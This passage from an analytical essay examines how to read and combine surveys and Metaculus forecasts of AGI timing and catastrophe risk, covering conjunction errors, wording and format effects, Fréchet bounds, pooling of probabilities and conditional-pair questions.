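| Only those two questions | 65% | 25% |
| Also asked for the number of men over 55, before the combination | 31% | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results like these to argue more generally that the right format makes many biases disappear. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the two sides' published exchange from 1996. He sympathizes with Gigerenzer's program, but less with the attempt to use it to discredit the original findings. That seems fair. A format that removes most errors is very useful to anyone designing a survey, but most AI surveys and interviews don't use it, so their answers remain open to the error.

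AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so there is no group of cases to count. But a forecaster can imagine 100 futures that seem equally plausible to her and say how many contain AGI by 2030, how many contain a catastrophe, and how many contain both. If counting imagined futures worked as well as counting did for questions about heart attacks, most conjunction errors would disappear.

The third explanation is random noise. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 20% chance and that early AGI and a catastrophe together have an 18% chance, but each answer she gives is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of five points. She would then give the combination a higher probability than catastrophe alone 39% of the time. If she believed the combination had a 10% chance, she would do so only 8% of the time. If noise is the cause, errors should be frequent when the two probabilities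 are close together and rare when they are far apart. This explanation also fits the coherent averages reported in *Surprisingly Rational*.

Simple noise of this kind can't explain the Linda result. If errors are as likely to be upward as downward, people should rate the combination as more probable than its component at most half the time, but 85% of students did so. A more elaborate noise model could explain more, because an estimate near zero has more room to be too high than too low. Noise therefore raises small probabilities on average, and it may raise them more when the question is complicated. Tversky and Kahneman reject the idea that people have coherent beliefs with errors on top, and suspect that "incoherence is more than skin deep". Whether noise explains an error probably depends on the question. A forecaster who gives 20% to catastrophe and 21% to catastrophe with early AGI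 most likely thinks the two are about equally probable. One who gives 5% and 20% has probably answered a conditional question or been swayed by a story.

### Wording in the AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys of AI researchers contain a similar pattern. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They used three wordings to ask for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and each respondent saw one, chosen at random. The shares in the last column are from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which has the same title.

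| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, but its median and mean probabilities were higher than those for extinction from AI overall. The 2022 survey had the same result with far fewer respondents. In that survey, the median was 5% for extinction from AI (149 respondents) and 10% for extinction through loss of control (162 respondents), and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

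The doubled median exaggerates the difference between the two wordings. In 2023, just under half of respondents gave at least 10% for one wording and just over half did for the other, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

No respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs. If everyone would have answered all the wordings coherently, the mean for loss of control should not have been higher, except by chance. So the wording affected some people's answers, but nobody can tell whose. "Inability to control" may have supplied a cause, as the invasion of Poland did. Some respondents may also have assumed that people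 can't control AI and estimated the chance of extinction on that condition.

Another comparison gives better evidence about individuals. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers), assuming that it will exist at some point. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. The 1,321 people who answered the first extinction question were a random sample of the respondents, so their own mean for this outcome must have been close to 9%. But they gave extinction or disempowerment, which is a narrower outcome, a mean of 16.2%. At least some of them must therefore have given the narrower outcome a higher probability than the broader one.

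Some of those people therefore gave incoherent answers, assuming they regarded permanent disempowerment as extremely bad and didn't think AI was more likely to cause extinction if it never reached that level. Both assumptions seem reasonable for most respondents. The format probably contributed to the incoherence, because anyone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to decide how much to give the good ones.

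Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a page of answers to critics of the survey, combines answers to the three wordings. She argues that if one group gives at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, and another gives at least 5% to extinction from loss of control, then researchers as a whole must give at least 5% to extinction from AI at any time and in any way. This follows if people's probabilities are coherent. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control wording would put the overall median at 10% or more, and the people who answered the overall question had a median of 5%. Their direct answers support the 5% figure better than Grace's argument does.

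### All tasks and all occupations

The dates in the same surveys differ by much more. Grace and colleagues asked one random subset of respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another the same question about every *occupation*, a milestone called "full automation of labor".

| | All tasks, 2022 | All occupations, 2022 | All tasks, 2023 | All occupations, 2023 |
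|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance | 2060 | 2164 | 2047 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Machines should then be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, but respondents in 2023 forecast the occupation milestone 69 years later. They gave the more demanding milestone, doing every task, a higher probability of being reached by 2047, which is the pattern of a conjunction error.

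Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That would account for it, but the instructions for both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have made the same mistake of considering adoption, as Grace and colleagues suggest.

The questions differed in two other ways. One is that only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answer is conditional. This could account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Suppose a respondent gives a 90% chance to machines doing all tasks by 2116 if there is no disruption. For her unconditional chance to be 50%, she would have to think disruption about 44% likely and certain to delay the milestone past 2116.

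Before estimating when full automation would happen, the people asked about occupations had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about the manual skill surgery requires, or about whichever job seems hardest to automate, could easily make full automation seem further away. This would be the reverse of unpacking an "or", because people who see a list of everything that has to happen think of what could delay it.

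The answer format also changed the dates. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. The others gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For all tasks, the wait for a 50% chance was 17 years with the first format and 34 with the second, whereas someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers in both. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and give them equal weight, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

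AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests describing the results as forecasts of when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations". Combining the questions gives a single date, but it hides how much respondents' answers differed between them. A reader who wants to link the date to a catastrophe would not know which milestone the catastrophe is supposed to follow.

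A newer survey could show whether the gaps have lasted. Grace ran another wave in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. AI Impacts had not posted them by January 2026, and in April Sarma and colleagues were still treating the 2023 wave as the latest large survey. AI has advanced so much since the 2023 wave that its forecast dates are of little use for predicting when the milestones will arrive, but they are still good evidence of how much wording matters.

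### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect of wording in a 2023 survey of college graduates from the general public. Respondents who were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

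The second group had both a new answer format and a list of examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Both probably matter. A box for a percentage suggests a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone who has just read about lightning will think of far smaller numbers, and may feel that extinction should be even less likely.

Grace doubts that this undermines the answers of AI researchers. A person whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny fraction of a percent. If the figures came from unfamiliarity with small probabilities, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI should have given lower figures than the others, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. It is also unclear whether the lower answers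 are better, because the examples may have corrected people's sense of scale or simply given them a different number to start from.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, because most had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. This is a plausible prediction rather than a result. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an answer by a factor of 750.

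Anyone combining forecasts should therefore check that the numbers come from the same question format. Suppose a member of the public gives extinction from AI a 2% chance in one format and extinction from any cause a 1 in 15 million chance in another. The apparent conjunction error, a factor of 300,000, may come entirely from the difference in format.

### Repairing incoherent numbers

When a forecaster's probabilities break a bound and the wording doesn't explain it, at least one of them must change, but arithmetic alone isn't enough to tell which. Tversky and Kahneman warn against even using her probability for "A and B" as a lower bound for A, since that estimate may be the wrong one. It is best to show her the conflict and let her resolve it. If that isn't possible, a reader can look for the coherent set of probabilities closest to hers.

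The method starts from the same list of possible worlds that gives the range for a joint probability. No set of probabilities for those worlds can match all her forecasts exactly, so the reader finds the set that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the forecasts it implies and hers.

For the forecaster who gave 10% to catastrophe and 15% to early AGI with a catastrophe, the nearest coherent set is 12.5% for each. These numbers have a useful property. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that lower scores are better. The repaired pair beats the original in every possible case:

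| What happens | Score of 10% and 15% | Score of 12.5% and 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0325 | 0.0313 |
| Catastrophe without early AGI | 0.8325 | 0.7813 |
| Early AGI and a catastrophe | 1.5325 | 1.5313 |

Only the total is guaranteed to improve. If there is no catastrophe, her original 10% was a better forecast of that event than 12.5%.

The same method can spread a correction over several numbers. The example expert's 60% for AGI by 2030 and 20% for catastrophe conflict with a 40% chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2030. The nearest coherent set is about 59%, 22.7% and 38.4%. Each number moves by less than three percentage points, whereas changing only one would mean moving it by at least four. This calculation is harder because it multiplies two unknowns, the probability of AGI by 2030 and the conditional probability of catastrophe.

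The result also depends on how the reader measures distance. If the reader trusts the first forecaster's 10% twice as much as her 15%, and weights the squared differences accordingly, both numbers become 11.7%. For very small probabilities, the choice can change the result greatly. Suppose one person had given extinction both a 5% chance and a 1 in 15 million chance. The midpoint is 2.5% if the reader measures distance by subtraction, but about 1 in 17,000 if the reader compares ratios.

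The nearest coherent set is also usually too extreme to be anyone's real view, because the method stops adjusting the numbers as soon as they are barely coherent. If catastrophe and the combination both have a probability of 12.5%, the forecaster must believe that catastrophe is impossible unless AGI arrives by 2030. The expert's repaired numbers imply the same.

The true correction is therefore often larger than the smallest one that makes the estimates consistent. The estimates of 13.4 words ending in "ing" and 4.7 words with "n" in sixth place need to change by a factor of about three to become consistent. But people also know words such as "present" and "content", which fit only the second description. Tversky and Kahneman point out that someone who thinks half of the "n" words end in "ing" would need a correction by a factor of about six. Similarly, asking the forecaster how likely a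 catastrophe is if AGI has *not* arrived by 2030 would improve the repair more than a better measure of distance. An answer of 5% would rule out 12.5% for both probabilities, because it implies that a catastrophe could also happen without early AGI.

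## From survey medians to what any one expert believes

A survey's medians can describe a person who doesn't exist, even if every respondent is coherent. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2028 | 5% |
| Dev | 2033 | 60% |
| Esther | 2045 | 25% |

The median date for AGI is 2033, which is Dev's forecast, and the median risk of catastrophe is 25%, which is Esther's. Dev puts the risk at more than 50%, and Esther expects AGI in 2045. A news report would probably say that the typical expert expects AGI by 2033 and sees a one in four chance of catastrophe, but neither Dev nor Esther believes both.

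Medians can also be inconsistent with each other even when every respondent's answers are consistent. Karger and colleagues made sure that each person's probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress added up to 100%. Among their 121 economists and AI experts, the median probabilities were 30%, 50% and 10%, which add up to 90%. Averages would still add up to 100%, but a few high answers can raise the average for one outcome. The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%, though their median was 10%.

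### How many people hold both views

The Fréchet bounds apply to shares of respondents as well as to probabilities. Epoch AI analyzed a survey of 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. According to Epoch AI, 90% of them expected human-level AI by 2040, and three quarters thought the chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes was above 10%. Since 10% lacked the first view and 25% lacked the second, between 65% and 75% held both.

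The range is wider for 2030. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by then, so between 25% and 50% both expected it and gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. The survey's organizers could replace either range with an exact figure by counting the respondents who hold both views.

"Expected" is weaker here than it sounds, because the original question, given in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), asked for the year by which the respondent saw a 50% probability of human-level AI. Someone who answered 2040 therefore counts as expecting it by 2040, although she thinks it equally likely not to have arrived by then. If she also gave an 11% probability to an extremely bad outcome, she is among those who hold both views. But her probability that human-level AI arrives by 2040 *and* turns out extremely badly could be zero, because all of her 11% could come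 from later arrivals.

A joint figure can therefore describe either how many people gave a certain pair of answers or how likely a given person thinks it is that two events will both happen. The 65% measures only the first, so it would be wrong to report that 65% of respondents see a serious chance of disaster from AI by 2040.

The summary also changes both events slightly. Epoch AI describes the milestone as AI that can do every task, "seemingly including robotics", but the question was about every *cognitive* task. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* confirms this. Epoch AI also gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The question was only whether the long-run impact would be "extremely negative for humanity", which could include a permanent dictatorship.

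Missing answers could lower the 65%. All the questions were optional, and Epoch AI reports no more than 380 answers to any benchmark or revenue question for which it gives a count. Suppose the questions about dates and risk also got 380 answers each, but not all from the same people. Then 342 people expected human-level AI by 2040, and 285 gave more than 10% to a very bad outcome. At least 206 people must be in both groups, which is only 49% of the 421.

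Adding a third characteristic weakens the conclusion further. Epoch AI suggests, "to oversimplify", thinking of the respondents as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences. About 58% had some AI experience but no more than five years of it (80% of the 73% with any experience). Combined with the 90% and the 75%, this means the description fits between 23% and 58% of respondents.

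### AI safety leaders in February 2026

In February 2026, people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers made public. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median risk estimate was 25%. These match the answers of the imaginary forecaster who named 2033 for AGI and a one in four chance of catastrophe, but there may be no single respondent who gave both.

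The median of 59 sorted answers is the thirtieth, so at least 30 respondents gave 2033 or earlier, and at least 30 gave a risk of 25% or more. These two groups must share at least one person, but the medians are consistent with their sharing only one.

A later date gives a more useful result. According to the published summary, 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. At least 30 respondents gave a risk of 25% or more, so at least 14 must have done both, since 43 and 30 add up to 14 more than 59. If exactly 30 gave a risk that high, the overlap is between 14 and 30 people, or 24% to 51% of respondents.

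For more striking combinations of views, the smallest possible overlap is zero. Nine people put the risk at 70% or more, and 13 gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030. Anywhere from none to all of the nine could be among the 13.

The answers also depend on the survey's definitions. For the risk question, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question didn't mention AI, so an answer could include the risk from nuclear war or a pandemic. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The survey defined AGI as systems able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Another respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer jobs.

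The published ranges measure how much people's best guesses differed, not how uncertain each person was. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2031 to 2036, but a single person's range can be far wider. Eli Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for the Automated Coder are 43 years apart.

### What a correlation between people means

The summary of the February survey also reports a correlation of −0.25 between respondents' AGI dates and their risk estimates. People with earlier dates tended to give slightly higher risk estimates. Differences in dates account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates (0.25 squared). On the best-fitting line, someone whose date is one standard deviation earlier than average gives a risk estimate about six percentage points higher than average, which is a quarter of the estimates' 24-point standard deviation. If the 59 people were a random sample of some larger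 group, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.48 to just above zero.

It is tempting to conclude that AI safety leaders think early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. They may well think so, but the correlation doesn't show it. Here are two forecasters who both think the opposite:

| | Farah | Gil |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 80% | 30% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2035 | 35% | 3% |
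| Catastrophe, given no AGI by 2035 | 60% | 13% |
| Catastrophe overall | 40% | 10% |

Farah expects AGI sooner than Gil and puts the risk four times as high, so a survey of people like them would find a negative correlation between forecast dates and risk estimates. But both think the risk is higher if AGI arrives after 2035, and neither would want to delay it for safety's sake. Farah's overall risk estimate is higher because she thinks AI is hard to control whenever it arrives. She may also think today's methods are more powerful than Gil does, which would explain her earlier date.

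A correlation of zero would be just as uninformative about individuals. Ada and Ben disagree completely about whether early AGI is dangerous, but both publish 60% and 20%. A survey of a hundred Adas and a hundred Bens would show no relation between dates and risk, because everyone would give the same two numbers.

The correlation compares different people's unconditional forecasts. Finding out whether any one person thinks early AGI is riskier requires asking that person how high the risk is if AGI arrives early and how high it is if AGI arrives late. Lifland published both forecasts in 2022.

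### Averages that do not combine

Suppose Hana gives AGI a 90% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if AGI arrives. Ivo gives AGI a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 90% chance if AGI arrives. Both think a catastrophe requires AGI.

| | Hana | Ivo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Catastrophe, given AGI | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Both experts put the risk of catastrophe at 9%. A reader who has only the averages for the first two rows and multiplies them gets 25%, almost three times what either expert believes. Dividing the average for catastrophe (9%) by the average for AGI (50%) gives an 18% chance of catastrophe given AGI, but the experts' own answers to that question average 50%.

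The 18% is the right forecast for someone who trusts Hana and Ivo equally and then sees AGI arrive. Hana thought this nine times as likely as Ivo did, so by Bayes' rule her conditional forecast now gets 90% of the weight and Ivo's gets 10%, which gives 18%. The 50% is the better figure for someone who thinks that being right about AGI's arrival is no sign of good judgement about its dangers. We can't determine by arithmetic which view is more reasonable, but a survey should at least make clear which figure it reports.

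Statisticians call combining several people's probabilities pooling, and averaging them is linear pooling, which works well on the cells of a table. The average of Hana's and Ivo's tables has 9% for AGI with catastrophe, 41% for AGI without catastrophe, and 50% for no AGI. These add up to 100%, and every marginal and joint probability is the average of the two forecasters'. The conditional probability of catastrophe given AGI is not, because it has to be calculated from the averaged table, which gives 18%. In 1981 Kevin McConway proved that linear pooling is essentially the only method in which the group's probability for any event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event.

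Linear pooling doesn't preserve independence. Suppose one forecaster gives early AGI and a fast takeoff a 90% chance each, another gives them 10% each, and both consider the two events independent. Their joint probabilities are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But each event has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%. In the pooled forecast, early AGI raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 82%, though neither forecaster thinks it makes a difference.

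A link between two events in a pooled forecast may come entirely from disagreement between forecasters. The link is real for someone who doesn't know which forecaster to believe, because early AGI would be evidence for the forecaster who expected both events. But the link doesn't reflect any expert's opinion about how AGI would affect takeoff.

Geometric pooling avoids this problem, but it can change a probability that all the forecasters agree on. It takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each cell, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If every forecaster thinks two events are independent, they stay independent in the pooled table for those two events. Geometric pooling also gives the same answer whether one pools the forecasts before or after learning that AGI has arrived. For Hana and Ivo, the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 50% either way. But the pooled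 cells are 18.75% for AGI with catastrophe, 18.75% for AGI without it, and 62.5% for no AGI. The pooled risk of catastrophe is therefore nearly 19%, although both forecasters said 9%.

Changing the pooling formula doesn't fully solve this. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in 1987 that, with five or more possible outcomes, the only method in a large class of reasonable pooling methods that always preserves independence is copying one expert. The theorem covers joint forecasts of AGI, takeoff and catastrophe, which have eight possible outcomes, but not forecasts of just two events, which have four.

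### The share of a panel and the chance of an event

In LEAP's first wave, in mid-2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress scenarios for 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in November 2025 and wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

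Critics on an online forum raised two objections. The first was that the scenarios were only the best match out of three, with no option for "none of these", so choosing "rapid" didn't mean expecting everything in that scenario to happen. The institute quickly accepted this. The second, which took longer to settle, was that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

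The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid anyway. Her answer is 23%, and her probability of rapid progress is zero. Or suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The share she should expect, on average, is

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%.

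Even this depends on how the institute scores the answers. If it penalizes the square of the error, as one critic reports, her best answer is 36%. If it penalized the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that share is by far the most likely.

By early December the institute had changed its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but we don't know how respondents understood it. The institute's own staff had described the question in different ways, and one superforecaster who took part said he had misread it. Some of the answers averaged into the 23% are probably estimates of the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario, and others are probabilities that the scenario will happen.

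The institute's researchers defended their approach by saying that they wanted questions they could score later. People will still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, they said, whereas a panel's verdict gives a definite answer. The researchers also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several questions. Both points are fair, but a question about a panel's verdict can also ask for a probability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's eighth wave did this by asking how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists.

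The law of total probability, which a reader might use to combine forecasts, weights each scenario by its probability. The 23% for rapid progress is a share of votes, so multiplying it by the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress would give a number with no clear meaning.

### What individual answers add

AI Impacts has published the full set of anonymized responses to its 2023 survey of AI researchers. Readers can therefore count how many people gave both of two particular answers instead of calculating bounds on that number. They can also check whether each person's answers are coherent, or multiply and divide each person's numbers before averaging, which avoids the problem in the Hana and Ivo example.

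Individual answers also narrow the range for joint probabilities that the survey never asked for. Suppose two experts each give probabilities for early AGI and for catastrophe, and all a reader knows is that both averages are 50%. The average joint probability could be anything from 0 to 50%. The individual answers might be either of these:

| | One expert's answers | The other's answers | Range for the average joint probability |
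|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% | 40% to 50% |
| Opposite order | 90% and 10% | 10% and 90% | 0% to 10% |

In the first case, one expert's joint probability must be between 80% and 90% and the other's between 0 and 10%, so the average of the two must be between 40% and 50%. That range is a fifth as wide as the one calculated from the experts' average forecasts, which runs from 0 to 50%. The range calculated from individual answers is never wider than the range calculated from the averages.

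Other people can also use the data to summarize the survey differently. AI Impacts' later reanalysis of the 2023 answers shows the middle half of the researchers' individual date curves, whereas the original chart showed a random selection. Readers can then see how widely researchers disagree about any given year.

Individual answers can reveal which beliefs go together. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 2.98 for "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", 3.06 for future AIs being tools without their own goals, and 3.13 for catastrophic risks being overstated. People who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that AIs will be tools and that we can always turn them off. This pattern isn't visible in the averages,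 which make the experts look neutral. Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

Describing experts as two opposed camps leaves out people who share views with both. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still be worth worrying about.

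When a survey follows the same people over time, individual answers also show who changed their minds, even if the average barely moves. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in both its first and eighth waves to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

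Publishing every answer would still leave some questions open. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different wordings, so only some of them answered any given pair of questions about dates and risk. If a survey asks each person for a date and a risk but never how one affects the other, its data contain marginal probabilities but no joint probabilities, so Ada's and Ben's rows would still be identical.

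Publishing full rows can also be awkward when the respondents are few and well known, because someone who knows the field might recognize one of 59 AI safety leaders from an unusual pair of numbers. A small table of counts would usually be enough. For the February 2026 survey, it would need four numbers: how many people gave both a 50% date by 2035 and a risk of at least 25%, how many gave only such a date, how many gave only such a risk, and how many gave neither.

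## How forecasting platforms ask these questions

Forecasting websites usually reveal even less about joint beliefs than surveys do, because users choose which questions to answer. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of the first general AI system on Metaculus, but only 168 have forecast whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Even a researcher with access to every individual answer would find few people who had answered both questions.

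### What Metaculus asks about AI

The main AGI question reads "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Manifold, a website where people trade on forecasts with play money, copied the question and its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it and assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a broad set of academic questions and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A separate question about "weakly" general AI has easier tests, including school mathematics and an old Atari game.

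Metaculus showed these community forecasts in 2026:

| Question | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 1,800 |
| First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 1,900 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 28.1 | 8.5 to 117 | 357 |

Manifold's copy of the general AI question gives 2036 instead of 2030. The two forecasts may still agree, because Manifold displays the mean date instead of the median.

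Metaculus has many overlapping questions about catastrophe, often written by its users. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) covers near-extinction from AI. In late 2025, the community gave extinction a 1% chance and near-extinction from AI a 2% chance.

Those numbers can be consistent, though they look like a conjunction error, because a few thousand survivors would count for lbiii's question and not for jzima's. Someone who held both views would have to give at least a 1% chance to AI leaving very few people alive, which would be strange. Rounding could explain most of the gap, as could differences between the 1,700 people who answered jzima's question and the 76 who answered lbiii's.

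### Which Metaculus forecasts fit together

Some of the questions suit the chain rule, because each assumes the event in the one before. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) supplies part of such a chain. Here it is with community forecasts from 2025:

| Step | Forecast | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| World population falls by at least 10% within five years, before 2100 | 35% | 35% |
| AI is the cause | 27% | 9.5% |
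| The fall is at least 95% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 0.6% |

The last forecast is for the population falling below 400 million for any reason, so it is only a rough match. But the results agree with the direct forecasts. As expected, the 2% probability of AI reducing humanity to under 5,000 people lies between the 2.8% for a 95% fall and the 0.6% for extinction.

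They have not always agreed so well. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that Metaculus users once gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while their other forecasts implied a 12% chance of a 95% fall in population. Both could be right only if extinction by 2100 followed at most 2.5% of such collapses. That is hard to reconcile with the 22% in the table, although the forecasts were made at different times.

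Dates are harder to combine. Adding the median gap of 28.1 months to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This may be partly because the general AI question requires building a model Ferrari, which a superintelligent program might not be able to do. But adding the two medians doesn't give a valid median for superintelligence. The published quartiles give a 75% chance of weak AGI by November 2029 and a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within 117 months. By the Fréchet floor, the chance of both is at least 50%, so there is at least an even chance of superintelligence by August 2039. Superintelligence can't come before weak AGI, so its median must be between September 2027 and August 2039. The full curves would narrow this range, though probably not to a single year.

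Another Metaculus question, shown alongside *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), is about how existential risk depends on when AGI arrives. It has the same form as Lifland's table of conditional forecasts. In late 2025, its 104 forecasters gave a 40% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 and 29% if it arrives in the 2030s. Forecasts on the date question put the chance of general AI by the end of 2029 between 25% and 50%. If AGI means the same thing in both questions, these forecasts imply a 10% to 20% chance that it arrives by then and leads to an existential catastrophe.

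This seems to clash with the 1% chance Metaculus users give to humans being extinct five years after AGI. The two forecasts are compatible if nearly all existential catastrophes would take longer than five years or leave people alive but without control of their future. An explanation at least as likely is that the two questions attracted people with different views.

The question about the date of extinction is also conditional. It asks when the last human will die *if* AI causes extinction before 2300. The median answer was July 2046 and the upper quartile was 2084, which implies at least a 75% chance that such an extinction would happen before 2100. But the community gives extinction before 2100 only a 1% chance. Together, these forecasts imply that the chance of extinction from AI by July 2046 is no more than about 0.7%.

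### Conditional pairs

Metaculus (2023) introduced the "conditional pair," a format in which forecasters state directly how they think two questions are related. Given two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child, they estimate the probability of the child if the parent resolves Yes and if it resolves No. Metaculus explains in the announcement that two people could give the same forecast for each question while having very different ideas of how the questions are related, as Ada and Ben do.

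In Metaculus's example, the parent question is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will have 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child question is whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, will fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition matches the parent's outcome. If Bing doesn't reach 5% and Alphabet's value still falls below $1 trillion, Metaculus scores the 44% forecast as it would for any question that resolves Yes, and doesn't score the 56% forecast.

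Calculating a joint probability from the pair also requires the probability of the parent. If that were 30%, the chance of both events would be about 17% (30% of 56%), and the overall chance of Alphabet's fall would be 47.6%. But the parent and child also have their own pages and forecasters, and the format allows the child's page to show 35%, which is incoherent because it is lower than either branch.

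Metaculus later allowed the child question to have a number or a date as its answer, such as the date people will reach Mars, depending on whether SpaceX reaches orbit. A forecaster then draws one probability curve for each branch. This format would suit AI takeoff well, with AGI by 2030 as the parent and the date of superintelligence as the child.

The parent still has to be a yes-or-no question, so a single pair can't link two date curves completely. Several pairs can. Suppose a forecaster answers for these two parents, with catastrophe as the child:

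| Parent | Chance of parent | Catastrophe, given parent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2028 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| AGI by 2029 | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Subtracting gives a 15% chance of AGI during 2029, and a 2% chance of AGI during 2029 with a catastrophe. Her forecasts therefore imply about a 13% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2029, a number that neither of her conditional answers gives. With a parent question for each year, the same subtraction gives the risk for every arrival year. Users can already do this on Metaculus, which lets them build conditional pairs from the parts of a question group, such as one with a separate deadline for each year.

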